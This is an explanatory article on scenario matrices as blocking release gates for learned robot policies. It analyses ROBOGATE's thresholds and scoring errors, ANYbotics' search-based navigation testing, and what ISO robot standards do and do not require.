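# Scenario matrices as release gates for robot policies

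## What a scenario matrix is and how it blocks a release

A scenario matrix is a fixed set of test situations that a robot's control policy goes through before release. The situations vary by factors such as the task, the type of stress and its severity. The matrix becomes a blocking release gate when a failure stops the release. Much of the vocabulary comes from automated vehicle testing, and developers of robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids have since borrowed it. It is harder to determine whether a pass justifies calling the robot safe in use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 dissertation, says that reliability at deployment "differs fundamentally" from strong performance in controlled evaluation.

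### Why a trained policy needs this kind of test

A robot policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output actions. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a VLA called π0.5. At each decision, it receives camera images, a sentence such as "pick up the purple cube" and the robot's current joint positions, and returns a sequence of 50 joint commands. Their robot carried out 25 of these before the model received new images, so at 30 to 50 commands a second, the arm moved for half a second or more on old information.

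An engineer can read a conventional controller and compare two versions line by line. A trained policy consists of numerical weights, and no one can tell from them what the arm will do. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that a retrained skill "carries no changelog". Developers therefore have to run it many times and count how often it succeeds. Results also vary between training runs. On one long simulated task, the best success rate that a single training method reached ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, depending only on the random seed.

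Training that improves one behaviour can also break another. On the two-armed robot that Garg and colleagues used, the original π0.5 moved towards the right object but never grasped it. After they trained it further on demonstrations of picking things up, grasping largely recovered, but the robot stopped making the placing motion that the original model had at least attempted. It also reached for a green cube when the instruction named a purple one. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on physical arms, scoring each task from 0 to 100 with credit for partial completion. Models trained on a single task scored 100 on the first task in the series and 97.5 on the second. A model trained on five tasks in turn ended with 20 and 0 on those two. Mixing stored demonstrations of the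 older tasks into the training prevented nearly all the loss.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), however, reports that large pretrained models keep old skills far better than small policies trained from scratch, and that knowledge often survives inside the network even where performance drops. Zhu and colleagues reply that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the pretraining data. This disagreement matters little for a release decision. Knowledge left in the weights doesn't help a worker whose robot has stopped putting parts down properly, and neither finding lets a developer predict which update will do damage. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting old-task retention and new-task learning separately, because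 quick gains on new tasks can hide losses on old ones.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats a release as the weights together with image preprocessing, controller settings, firmware and calibration, because a change to any of these can invalidate earlier test results. A pass therefore applies only to the exact combination of software and hardware that was tested. For example, new weights installed with an old convention for the units of movement can turn a useful correction into an unintended movement.

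### From a description to a verdict

A scenario describes a test situation: the surroundings, the task, the robot's configuration and what happens during the run. Testers write scenarios at several levels of detail. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, a testing framework for mobile robots, use three, which look like this for an arm that hands parts to a worker:

- An abstract scenario names the elements and the relations between them without numbers. The arm hands over a part while something partly blocks the camera.
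- A logical scenario gives each variable a range. The obstruction hides 20% to 60% of the part, and the worker stands 0.6 to 1.0 metres away.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value. The obstruction hides 40% of the part, and the worker stands at 0.8 metres.

The names differ between fields. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed functional, logical and concrete scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as a car following a truck round a motorway bend. According to the survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023), later researchers added a fourth level, abstract, between functional and logical.

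Only concrete scenarios can be run, and a range of continuous values contains infinitely many of them, so someone has to choose which ones to run. A concrete scenario becomes a test case only when the tester adds the expected behaviour. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, gives the example of a restaurant robot. The robot starts in the kitchen with a map loaded and receives a command to drive to Table 3. It must plan a path without collisions, never exceed 0.8 metres per second, stop within 0.3 metres of the table and signal that it has finished.

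An episode is one complete run of one scenario. Replaying recorded sensor data does not count, because a changed policy would have acted differently and so produced different observations. Testers repeat episodes to separate consistent failures from chance ones. Pasch and colleagues ran each of 5,480 configurations of a simulated wheeled robot 20 times. In the tests of safe distance from obstacles, 94% of the failed runs came from configurations that failed all 20 times, so a single run of each would have exposed them. In the tests with noisy and missing laser data, the share was 33%. Most of those failures were intermittent, and one run per configuration would have missed many of them.

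The oracle is the rule that decides whether an episode passed. Pasch and colleagues based their safety oracle on the robot's braking distance. At a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.05 metres to stop. They added the radii of the robot and the obstacle to this distance, and failed any run in which the robot came closer to the obstacle than the total. An oracle that counted only collisions would have passed some of these runs.

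The outer boundary for the scenarios is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the robot is designed to operate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that experts have traditionally defined it by hand early in development. For a workshop arm, it might specify indoor use, one worker at a time, normal lighting and parts under a kilogram. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that ISO 34503, the standard for describing ODDs in automated driving, separates the ODD, which covers the conditions the vehicle can handle, from the target operational domain, which covers the conditions in which it is to operate. If the workshop's evening shift is darker than the arm's ODD allows, a matrix drawn from the ODD contains no episode that resembles that shift.

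### Benchmarks, regression tests and gates

A benchmark ranks policies by running them all on the same tasks, so one always comes first, even when none is fit for use. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight*, describe such a case at the robot maker XPENG Robotics. They ranked a pool of whole-body controllers for a humanoid by success rate and average joint-position error, then put the winner through seven further checks. It passed the checks on following commands, gait symmetry, foot clearance and style. It was not ready to deploy because it failed those on hip joint speed, foot and torso angles at touchdown, and range of arm movement.

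A regression test compares a new version with the one it would replace. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot training data, links every evaluation trial to the candidate's parent policy and records where the candidate does worse. *Physical AI* recommends separating results by hardware configuration, because a better fleet average can hide a decline on one version of the gripper. Since the old version sets the standard, a candidate can pass a regression test by matching a poor predecessor, and small declines tolerated over successive releases can add up to a large one.

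A blocking gate determines whether a version can be released, and it needs a threshold, an owner and a rule for exceptions. The threshold must be set before the results are known, or the developer can fit it to the candidate's score. It usually combines several conditions. *ROBOGATE* (2026), for instance, requires five metrics to meet their limits at the same time. A regression test can also serve as a gate if its result has consequences for the release. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a candidate goes through a trial period while the current policy remains available as a fallback. The candidate replaces the current policy only if it meets every requirement.

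The owner is the person or body with the authority to stop the release. In *RoboLineage*, software recommends one of four routes (deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data) and lists the approvals required, but an operator must confirm any deployment or rollback. The exception rule determines what happens to a candidate that falls short in some respect. If the owner can waive any failure without giving reasons, the gate is in practice advisory. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) allows four outcomes: activation, conditional activation, human review, and rejection. Where robots share space with people, it requires approval for higher-risk activations.

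A gate can release a policy that is not good enough, which is a false pass, or stop one that is good enough, which is a false block. Qin and colleagues deliberately degraded twelve skill modules and ran them through their gate. It stopped all twelve, though they admit that its calibration nearly guaranteed this result. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the sound candidates.

### Four kinds of stress

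A policy may work only because it has not met difficult conditions. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, argued that developers should test autonomous robots with rain, people in the way, a sticky wheel, and combinations of these. The matrices discussed here sort such difficulties into four categories.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained under and those it runs under. For example, if a camera mount works slightly loose, every image comes from an unfamiliar angle. When Garg and colleagues changed the head camera's view in simulation, their base policy's success rate fell from 90.8% to 51.6%.

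Occlusion is the partial or full blocking of a sensor's view of something that matters to the task or to safety. For example, a worker reaching for a part may hide it from the camera with their forearm just as the gripper should let go.

An adversarial human deliberately obstructs, misleads or misuses the robot. For example, a worker might hold out an open hand and pull it away as the gripper opens, so the part falls. A distracted worker can make the same movement without meaning to, so the same test covers both.

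Hardware faults are failures of the machine itself, such as a gripper motor that overheats and loses force. Testers usually cause these faults on purpose, a practice called fault injection. Pasch and colleagues did this in simulation by discarding up to 15% of the messages from the robot's laser scanner.

The categories can overlap. A loose camera mount is both a hardware defect and a source of distribution shift, and the label affects what the developer does next. *Physical AI* says the right remedy for a loose mount is repair and recalibration, and warns that retraining after every deviation risks teaching the policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

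### Failing the task and causing harm

A release gate needs one test for completing the task and another for harm, because a single score for "success" can hide either a safe stop or a harmful collision. An arm that stops when a hand appears in its path, and stays stopped, fails the task test but passes the harm test. An arm that delivers the part on time but strikes the worker's knuckles on the way fails the harm test.

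If a developer measures only harm, a robot that never moves can score almost perfectly. Qin and colleagues built a software shield to block unsafe actions and scored it by how many violations it removed. On five of six simulated tasks, the shield removed 98% to 100% of violations, but it did so by discarding the policy's entire action on most steps, and the robot completed none of the six tasks.

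Results from Li and colleagues show how far the two measures can differ in ordinary testing. In 96 simulated episodes, a humanoid had to find a visitor in a car showroom and present a vehicle. It completed 58 episodes, failed 21 without a collision, and failed 17 in which it touched objects in the scene. A gate that counted only completions would treat all 38 failures the same.

Stopping can also cause harm. *Physical AI* points out that a loaded arm may need to keep supporting its load. If an arm cuts power to its gripper while holding a heavy part above someone's foot, the part could fall on it.

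### A matrix for an arm that hands over parts

Suppose a factory uses a robot arm to hand parts to a worker at a bench. Its three tasks are to pick a named bracket from a bin and hand it over, pass a screwdriver handle-first, and take a finished part back and set it in a tray. The developer tests each task under all four kinds of stress, at three severities.

| Stress | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
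|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift: camera mount turned | 1 degree | 3 degrees | 6 degrees |
| Occlusion: share of the part hidden | one quarter | one half | three quarters |
| Adversarial human | pulls the hand away once | pulls the hand away repeatedly | reaches into the arm's path |
| Hardware fault: loss of gripping force | 10% | 25% | 40% |

Each combination of task, stress and severity is a cell. There are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells, and the arm runs 20 episodes in each, 720 in all. The part starts in a slightly different place in each episode of a cell. The developer draws these positions once and reuses them, so every candidate is tested on the same 720 concrete scenarios. The task is still possible at every severity, so an arm that stops and does not resume has failed.

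Even so, 20 episodes stand in for countless untested situations. Generalizing to those situations relies on what Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot behaves the same way in all situations that a test suite treats as equivalent.

The release goes ahead only if the arm meets two rules. Under the task rule, it must succeed in at least 18 of the 20 episodes in each of the 36 cells, so a strong result in one cell cannot make up for 17 successes in another. Under the collision rule, it must not collide with a person in any of the 720 episodes. Contact through the part as it changes hands does not count as a collision.

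The factory's safety engineer, who does not report to the team that trained the policy, is responsible for the gate. The engineer may grant exceptions to the task rule but not to the collision rule. To grant one, the engineer must narrow the ODD, for example by withdrawing the screwdriver task until a new policy passes the cells for that task, and record the reason.

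## Two robot release gates described in detail

Two published cases describe a robot test suite in enough detail to follow it from design to results. The first is a simulated gate for robot arms. Its pass rule is public, but the evidence for the gate comes from simulated runs rather than from releases it stopped or allowed. The second is the testing process at ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes the four-legged inspection robot ANYmal. Its engineers tested real release candidates, but the company keeps the results confidential.

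### A simulated gate for robot arms

Byungjin Kim of AgentAI, a Seoul company, published *ROBOGATE* in March 2026 and later revised it. The gate runs in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. On a developers' forum, Kim presented *ROBOGATE* as an answer to the question "Is this learned policy safe to deploy on a real production line?"

The robot's only task is to pick up an object and put it down at a target. An episode succeeds if the object comes to rest within 3 centimetres of the target. It fails if the gripper closes without touching the object, if the object falls on the way, if the arm touches anything else in the scene, or if 15 seconds pass. The suite contains 68 scenarios in four groups.

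| Group | Scenarios | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 | Standard objects (7), standard lighting (7), centred placement (6) |
| Edge cases | 15 | Small objects, heavy objects, objects at the edge, occluded objects, transparent objects (3 each) |
| Adversarial | 10 | Low light (3), clutter (3), slippery surface (2), moving disturbance (2) |
| Randomised | 23 | Lighting (10), colour (5), position (5), camera (3) |

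The suite mostly tests distribution shift, by changing the lighting, colour, position and camera. Three scenarios test occlusion. The other two kinds of stress are missing, since no scenario contains a person or simulates a hardware fault. "Adversarial" here means difficult surroundings, such as clutter or poor light. An arm could pass all 68 scenarios without being tested on what it does when a worker reaches into its path, so a large part of Kim's question about production lines remains unanswered.

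To pass, a policy must meet all five of these limits:

- It succeeds in at least 92% of episodes.
- It has no collisions.
- It drops the object in at most 3% of episodes.
- Its average episode lasts at most 1.1 times as long as the baseline's.
- Its rate of missed grasps is at most 1.2 times the baseline's.

The baseline is a scripted controller, a program that follows fixed steps and calculates the joint angles for each one. It missed no grasps in the 68 scenarios, so the limit of 1.2 times the baseline is also zero, and a single missed grasp blocks a learned policy. The limits are looser for drops. They apply to totals over the whole suite, so a policy could drop the object in both slippery-surface scenarios and still pass. Its drop rate would be 2.9% (2 of 68 episodes), and if it succeeded in the other 66, its success rate would be 97%. The factory's per-cell rule for the hand-over arm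 would block such a policy.

### Seven failures and a perfect score

In the revised *ROBOGATE*, seven VLA entries each scored 0 out of 68, and the scripted controller scored 68. The VLA entries include OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, and Octo-Small, which has 27 million. Two others are versions of GR00T N1.6, Nvidia's model for general-purpose robots, one of which had extra training on a benchmark.

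On GitHub, the developer (liveplex-cpu, in *[Benchmark] RoboGate*) breaks down the failures of three models. OpenVLA missed the object in every episode. Octo-Small and the larger Octo-Base missed it in 79% of episodes and collided with something in the other 21%. OpenVLA is 260 times the size of Octo-Small but did no better, so the developer blames a mismatch between the training and test conditions.

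The first version of the paper reported that Octo-Small succeeded in 21 of 68 scenarios, including 9 of the 20 nominal ones, and that the scripted controller had a 94% success rate. According to a note in that version, Octo-Small never ran because its software was incompatible with the simulator's, so Kim modelled its expected behaviour from published performance figures. The revised paper reports no successes for Octo-Small, which means the estimate was far too high, even for the nominal scenarios.

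The suite can still serve as a blocking gate with results like these, since a policy that cannot pick up a standard object in standard light should not go into a factory that uses the same setup. But when all seven entries score zero, the results cannot be used to rank them or identify their particular weaknesses. Failure with a transparent object would normally suggest a problem with transparency, but these policies also failed with ordinary objects, so the edge cases and adversarial scenarios added no information.

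The adapter Kim wrote to connect a VLA to the simulator could also explain the zeros. It gives the model an image from a camera above the workspace and rescales the model's movement commands so that one step moves the gripper by at most 2 centimetres. A model trained with a different camera position or movement scale could fail every scenario for that reason alone. The scripted controller does not need the adapter, so its 68 successes show that the task is possible but not that the adapter works.

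A learned policy trained in this same simulator would be a useful control. If it handled the nominal scenes, the other models' zeros would be stronger evidence against the models themselves. Testing it would also give a first indication of how often the gate blocks a good learned policy, which cannot yet be estimated because no learned policy has passed.

*ROBOGATE* emphasizes the result for the GR00T version with extra training most. That model scored 97.65% on LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in the MuJoCo simulator, but 0% in Isaac Sim. Kim concludes that performance on academic benchmarks does not predict readiness for deployment. The comparison shows that a model can score high in one setup and fail in another, but not why, because the tasks, scenes and camera changed along with the simulator, and the model had trained specifically for LIBERO. Both scores also come from simulation, so neither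 establishes how the model would perform on a physical arm.

### A confidence score that rewards failure

Alongside the five limits, *ROBOGATE* has a "confidence score" out of 100. The score consists of up to 30 points for the overall success rate, 25 for having no collisions, 20 for a cycle time close to the baseline's, 15 for success in the edge cases and 10 for matching the baseline's success rate. The version of GR00T with extra training never completed the task but still scored 49.

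That score is impossible under the paper's own formula. A policy with no successes gets no points for overall success, edge cases or the comparison with the baseline, which leaves a maximum of 25 + 20 = 45. liveplex-cpu also lists the scripted controller's score as 76, but succeeding in all 68 scenarios without a collision earns 30 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 80 points before any credit for cycle time. The printed formula therefore cannot have produced both scores.

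Kim defends the score by saying it separates policies that fail safely from policies that fail dangerously. GR00T had no collisions, while another entry, SmolVLA, had 66 and scored 1. That difference matters, but the collision count already shows it. When collisions are combined with the other components, a policy that never completed the task and never hit anything gets close to half marks, which a manager could easily read as half ready. The risk is greater because liveplex-cpu attaches pass, warning and fail thresholds to the score, so a developer has two verdicts to choose from.

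Anyone trying to reproduce the scripted controller's perfect result also needs to check whether the software ran with the simulator. liveplex-cpu's test plan expects 68 passes in a "mock" mode that works without it, so a report of 68 out of 68 is not, by itself, evidence that a simulated arm moved. The test plan does not show that the paper's figures came from mock mode.

### What happens outside the 68 scenarios

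Kim also ran a much larger experiment to find the conditions under which the arm starts to fail. It varied eight parameters:

- the friction of the object's surface, from 0.05 to 1.2
- its mass, from 0.05 to 2 kilograms
- how far its centre of mass lies from the middle
- its size, from 2 to 12 centimetres
- its shape
- its placement
- random error in the arm's joint positions
- the number of obstacles, from none to five

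In the first stage, *ROBOGATE* used Latin hypercube sampling for the five continuous parameters: size, mass, friction, centre of mass and joint error. This method divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and draws one value from each slice, so the samples cover each parameter's full range. Kim drew 10,000 configurations for a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. A scripted controller succeeded in 33.3% of them. On a second arm, a UR5e with a suction gripper, the success rate was 74.3%, though that test varied only five parameters and left out friction.

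The paper refers to a scripted controller in both the sampling experiment and the 68-scenario test. It describes only one such controller but never states that both used the same one. If they did, a controller with a perfect score on the release suite fails two thirds of the time when conditions vary more widely. For example, the controller passed all three heavy-object scenarios in the suite, but in the sampling experiment, the Franka's success rate with objects above 0.935 kilograms fell from 21.4% to 6.6% as the objects got heavier.

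The 33.3% figure undermines the uniformity hypothesis for this suite, so three successes with heavy objects cannot represent heavy objects in general. A developer who wants to rely on those successes has to specify which masses and surfaces the robot will handle. The figure does not predict performance in a factory, because Kim spread the samples evenly over ranges that include extremely slippery and heavy objects, and a real production line may handle none of these.

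The second stage focused on conditions with uncertain outcomes, because configurations in which the arm nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails reveal little about where the boundary between success and failure lies. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept those in which the Franka succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Kim then drew another 10,000 configurations from the kept bins, 30% of them with objects that were both slippery and fairly heavy, where success fell most steeply. All 30,000 runs, including those on the UR5e, took under 14 hours on one workstation.

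This extra stage slightly improved a statistical model for predicting failures. Given one failed run and one successful run, the model assigned the higher risk to the failed one 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4% with the first stage alone. *ROBOGATE* attributes the gain to the targeted sampling and says both sides of the comparison used 20,000 runs. But it lists only 10,000 evenly spread runs on the Franka, so some or all of the gain may come from having twice as much data.

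### A boundary formula and its errors

From the 20,000 Franka runs, Kim fitted a formula that predicts success from friction (μ) and mass in kilograms (m), without regard to the other six parameters:

log-odds of success = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely. Setting them to zero and solving for μ gives the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time:

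μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 0.1-kilogram object, this gives 0.43, which matches the text of *ROBOGATE*. For a 1-kilogram object, it gives 1.888 / 2.291 = 0.82, but the text gives 0.62. This error is unsafe because the formula predicts success in only 39% of attempts with a 1-kilogram object at a friction of 0.62.

The paper's practical advice has a similar problem. It recommends using the Franka only for objects with friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kilograms, and only when the arm's joint error is below 0.01 radians. The friction and mass limits come from analyzing each parameter separately, even though the paper finds that low friction and high mass together are worse than either alone. An object with a friction of 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kilograms meets both limits, but the formula predicts 35% success. A well-calibrated arm should do better, since the formula averages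 over arms with larger joint errors, but the paper does not calculate how much better.

More importantly, a 50% boundary is the wrong one for a gate that requires 92%. By the same formula, a 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction of about 1.11 to reach 92% predicted success, which is close to the top of the tested range. For a 1-kilogram object, predicted success is only about 70% even at 1.2, the highest friction tested. A factory that used the 50% line to define its ODD would be operating the arm in conditions where it would fail the gate's success requirement. The boundary so far describes only a simulated arm, and Kim plans to check it with 500 trials on a physical Franka.

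### Searching for obstacle layouts that cause failures

ANYbotics' ANYmal robot walks through industrial plants to inspect equipment, and its navigation software has to steer it round obstacles. Obstacles can be arranged in a huge number of ways, and engineers who design layouts by hand tend to miss the awkward ones. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adopted two research tools originally built for drones. Surrealist generates the tests, and Aerialist runs them in simulation and sorts the outcomes. Connecting both to the robot's software took three months.

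Where *ROBOGATE* adjusts its sampling once, between its two stages, Surrealist uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next. Khatiri and colleagues call this an evolutionary search. The first author's dissertation, MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, sets out the steps:

1. An engineer writes a starting layout, called a seed. One seed in the ANYmal tests is a 10-metre walk past two boxes that stand 2 metres apart.
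2. Surrealist runs the seed in simulation and records the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle.
3. It makes one kind of change, such as moving a box, and runs the new layout.
4. If the robot came closer to an obstacle than before, Surrealist keeps the change and goes further in the same direction. If not, it returns to the best layout so far and tries a smaller change.
5. When that kind of change stops helping or has used up its share of the runs, Surrealist moves on to another, such as resizing or rotating an obstacle or shifting the robot's starting point. It stops when it has used up the total number of runs.

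The dissertation calls this an "adaptive greedy algorithm", which is a more precise name. Evolutionary algorithms usually keep a population of candidates and combine them, while Surrealist keeps only the best layout and improves on it. The search is therefore simple and needs little computation, but its results depend on the seeds. It is likely to miss a dangerous layout that looks nothing like any seed, or one that it could reach only by first making the test easier.

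ANYbotics' developers accepted distance to the nearest obstacle as a proxy for danger because a robot that passes close to obstacles is more likely to hit one. This measure doesn't steer the search toward layouts in which the robot hesitates in open space and never reaches its goal, although the search does find some of these failures.

Khatiri and colleagues sort the runs into three outcomes. In a success, the robot reaches its goal in time without a collision. In a safety stop, a separate safety function halts the robot because it has come critically close to an obstacle. In a timeout, the robot does not reach the goal in time. A safety stop causes no harm, but it still counts against the navigation software, which steered the robot so close to an obstacle that only the safety function prevented a collision.

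The tests covered a narrow part of what an inspection robot encounters. All the obstacles were static, and most were plain boxes, cylinders and walls. No person walked into the robot's path, and the search did not introduce hardware faults. Engineers at the company also noted that the tests lacked realistic sensor noise and the irregular shapes found in real plants. The search explored one kind of distribution shift, the arrangement of obstacles, in depth, but did little or nothing with the other three kinds of stress.

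### The pilot: two navigation algorithms

In the pilot, Khatiri and colleagues used five seeds and two experimental algorithms, A and B. They generated 429 tests against A, ran B on the same tests, and then generated 422 new tests against B.

| Algorithm | Tests | Success | Safety stop | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 429 generated against A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B | The same 429 | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
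| B | 422 generated against B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

Algorithm A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes it entered them too aggressively and triggered a safety stop, and sometimes it avoided gaps that were wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route. In one test with an L-shaped corridor, A cut the corner with 3 centimetres of clearance and the safety function halted it. B took a wider turn with 10 centimetres of clearance and finished.

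Nearly all of B's advantage came from fewer safety stops. The share of runs that ended in neither success nor a safety stop, which should be mainly timeouts, rose slightly, from 17.5% to 21.1%. B would therefore do much better on a gate that measured only harm, but the robot still failed to arrive in more than a quarter of these tests. The figures do not predict how often either algorithm would fail in a plant, because Surrealist made the layouts difficult by design.

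The comparison on the first 429 tests is also biased towards B, because the search had tuned them to A's weaknesses. The second suite, which was aimed at B, partly checks for this. B's success rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points on it, so B's lead was not due only to the choice of tests. A fuller check would have run A on the second suite too, but the published results do not include that.

Khatiri and colleagues also take the drop as evidence that the search can find each algorithm's particular weaknesses. The overall figures support this only weakly, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2.9 points between two sets of about 425 tests. The results for individual layouts are more informative. With the two cylinders, B's success rate fell from 98.3% to 76.3%. With the offset boxes, it rose from 69.2% to 89.8%, but safety stops went from none to 8.3%. The search had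 found dangerous arrangements of the offset boxes that the old suite did not contain, even though the higher success rate made the new tests look easier.

This is a practical argument for generating new tests for each candidate alongside the fixed suite. The fixed suite allows a fair comparison between versions only as long as developers have not tuned the software to it, and it cannot contain failures that only the new version has. The new tests can find those failures, but they cannot be used to compare versions fairly because each candidate gets a different set.

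### Six months of use, and whether it was a gate

After the pilot, ANYbotics' navigation team used the tools for six months, led by a senior engineer who had not taken part in the pilot. The team used three of the five seeds to generate a suite against the navigation software then in release, and ran four candidates for the next version on that suite. When field tests of the released software revealed two new types of failure, the team asked the first author to generate simulated tests aimed at them. The company has not published the suites, the failures or the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether a candidate did badly or what happened to it.

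Instead of the results, Khatiri and colleagues report a survey of eight of the company's engineers. All eight rated the tools effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and better than manual design for finding unusual cases. Seven said the tools had improved their team's ability to verify the software. However, five of the eight knew the tools only from presentations and discussions, and all eight had watched a 14-minute video about the project before answering. Two of the study's authors worked at the company. The survey is good evidence that the engineers found the tools useful, but much weaker evidence that fewer faults reached customers. Showing that would require counts of field failures before and after the tools were introduced.

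One engineer wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist". This is hard to reconcile with the two new failure types found in the field tests, unless the engineer meant that Surrealist could reproduce them once someone knew what to look for. Another engineer wanted more real-world validation before release, partly to catch unforeseen interactions.

The claim that the tests became a release gate rests on similar evidence. MazraehKhatiri writes that the team adopted the framework as "an essential pre-release validation gate", and supports this with a comment from one engineer, who would not release new navigation algorithms "if they were not tested with surrealist". That makes running the tests a condition of release, but does not require a particular result. Neither publication gives a threshold, names someone with the authority to stop a release, or explains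 how to handle exceptions. Asked in the survey where the tools were most valuable, all eight engineers chose regression testing and four chose release validation.

ANYbotics has not published a rule for blocking releases, though it may well have one internally. Public sources show that its tests informed release decisions, but they document no case in which the tests blocked a release. *ROBOGATE* gives exact thresholds but no example of a company holding back a product because of them.

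### A faster suite and a score for rare collisions

Running about 400 tests in the original suite took more than four hours, too slow for engineers who want to know quickly whether their latest navigation model is better. MazraehKhatiri describes a second version that uses Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that runs many robots in parallel on a graphics processor. This version completes 400 tests in under ten minutes on a laptop, and engineers can run it immediately after training.

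The slower suite is still needed alongside the faster one. The fast tests run in Isaac Gym, the simulator in which ANYbotics trains its models. The slower tests run in another simulator, Gazebo, with the model operating inside the robot's full software. A fault in how the model works with the rest of that software could pass the ten-minute suite and appear only in the four-hour one. The company then moves on to physical robots, first at its own facilities and later at pilot customers' sites.

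The gain in speed made it practical to run every test several times, and the dissertation uses these repeated runs in a new score, the "any-collision rate". This is the share of tests in which the robot collided at least once, whereas the ordinary collision rate is an average over all runs. Suppose a developer runs 400 tests 20 times each, and the robot collides once in each of 40 tests. The average collision rate is 40 out of 8,000 runs, or 0.5%, which looks negligible. The any-collision rate is 40 out of 400 tests, or 10%, and the developer can see that 40 layouts need attention.

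For a release gate, the second number is often more useful because it keeps many clean runs from hiding occasional collisions. However, it rises as a developer repeats each test more often, even if the robot stays the same. With a 1% chance of collision per run, a test has about a 10% chance of recording at least one collision in 10 runs and about a 39% chance in 50. Two versions are therefore comparable only if they had the same number of runs per test, and a threshold for the any-collision rate is meaningful only if the rule also fixes the number of runs.

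## What standards, regulations and safety cases ask of scenario tests

Kim and ANYbotics each designed their own tests. The rules for robots mostly require protective functions, such as a stop that works whatever the policy is doing, and do not specify a scenario matrix for a learned policy. New United Nations rules for automated vehicles do require scenario tests but leave much of the choice of scenarios to the manufacturer. In either field, a developer who wants to use a passed matrix as evidence of safety needs a safety case, which is an argument connecting the test results to the safety of the system.

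### Robot standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued new editions of both parts in February 2025. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper and the safeguards around the robot (ISO, 2025).

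Most of the requirements concern protective functions, including emergency stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. For work close to people, Part 1 also covers speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as someone approaches, and power and force limiting, which keeps contact forces low. The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

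The standard also sets how reliable these functions must be. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the default for a protective stop is performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can calculate this rate from the failure rates of sensors, relays and processors, but they have no comparable way to calculate how often a neural network will choose a dangerous movement. This helps explain why the rules rely on a separate stop.

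ISO 10218 requires some tests, and Part 1 contains fixed methods for measuring stopping time and distance, and the maximum force of the small, weak robots it puts in Class I. Its contents list has no heading for machine learning or scenario tests. The maker of the factory's hand-over arm would have to measure how far the arm travels after a stop signal, but would not have to test whether the policy can find a bracket half hidden by a forearm. An arm that stays within every speed and force limit can still hand someone a screwdriver blade-first.

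ISO 13482 applies to service robots used outside industry and medicine. In June 2026, a second edition to replace the 2014 one was awaiting formal approval. ISO's description covers requirements for physical contact between robots and people and information on functional safety (the reliability of protective functions), but not scenario tests of a learned policy.

A safe stop is harder to design for a robot that has to balance, because a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for such robots in industrial workplaces, whether they move on legs or wheels. Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, with a scope that includes reasonably foreseeable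 misuse. The draft's summary doesn't mention scenario tests of a learned policy. Such tests are arguably more necessary for a humanoid than for a fixed arm, because a humanoid's controller has to keep working for the robot to come to rest safely.

ISO 18646-5, approved on 24 July 2026, is the closest of these standards to a scenario test. It describes how to measure the locomotion of legged robots. The tests apply to the complete machine, and a buyer can use them to accept or reject a delivery, but ISO (2026) states that the document is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements". ISO also noted at the final-draft stage that the document does not specify which aspects of performance to test for a given type of robot. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), a Russian news report, said that the assessment would also cover perception and independent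 decisions, which goes well beyond the standard's stated scope.

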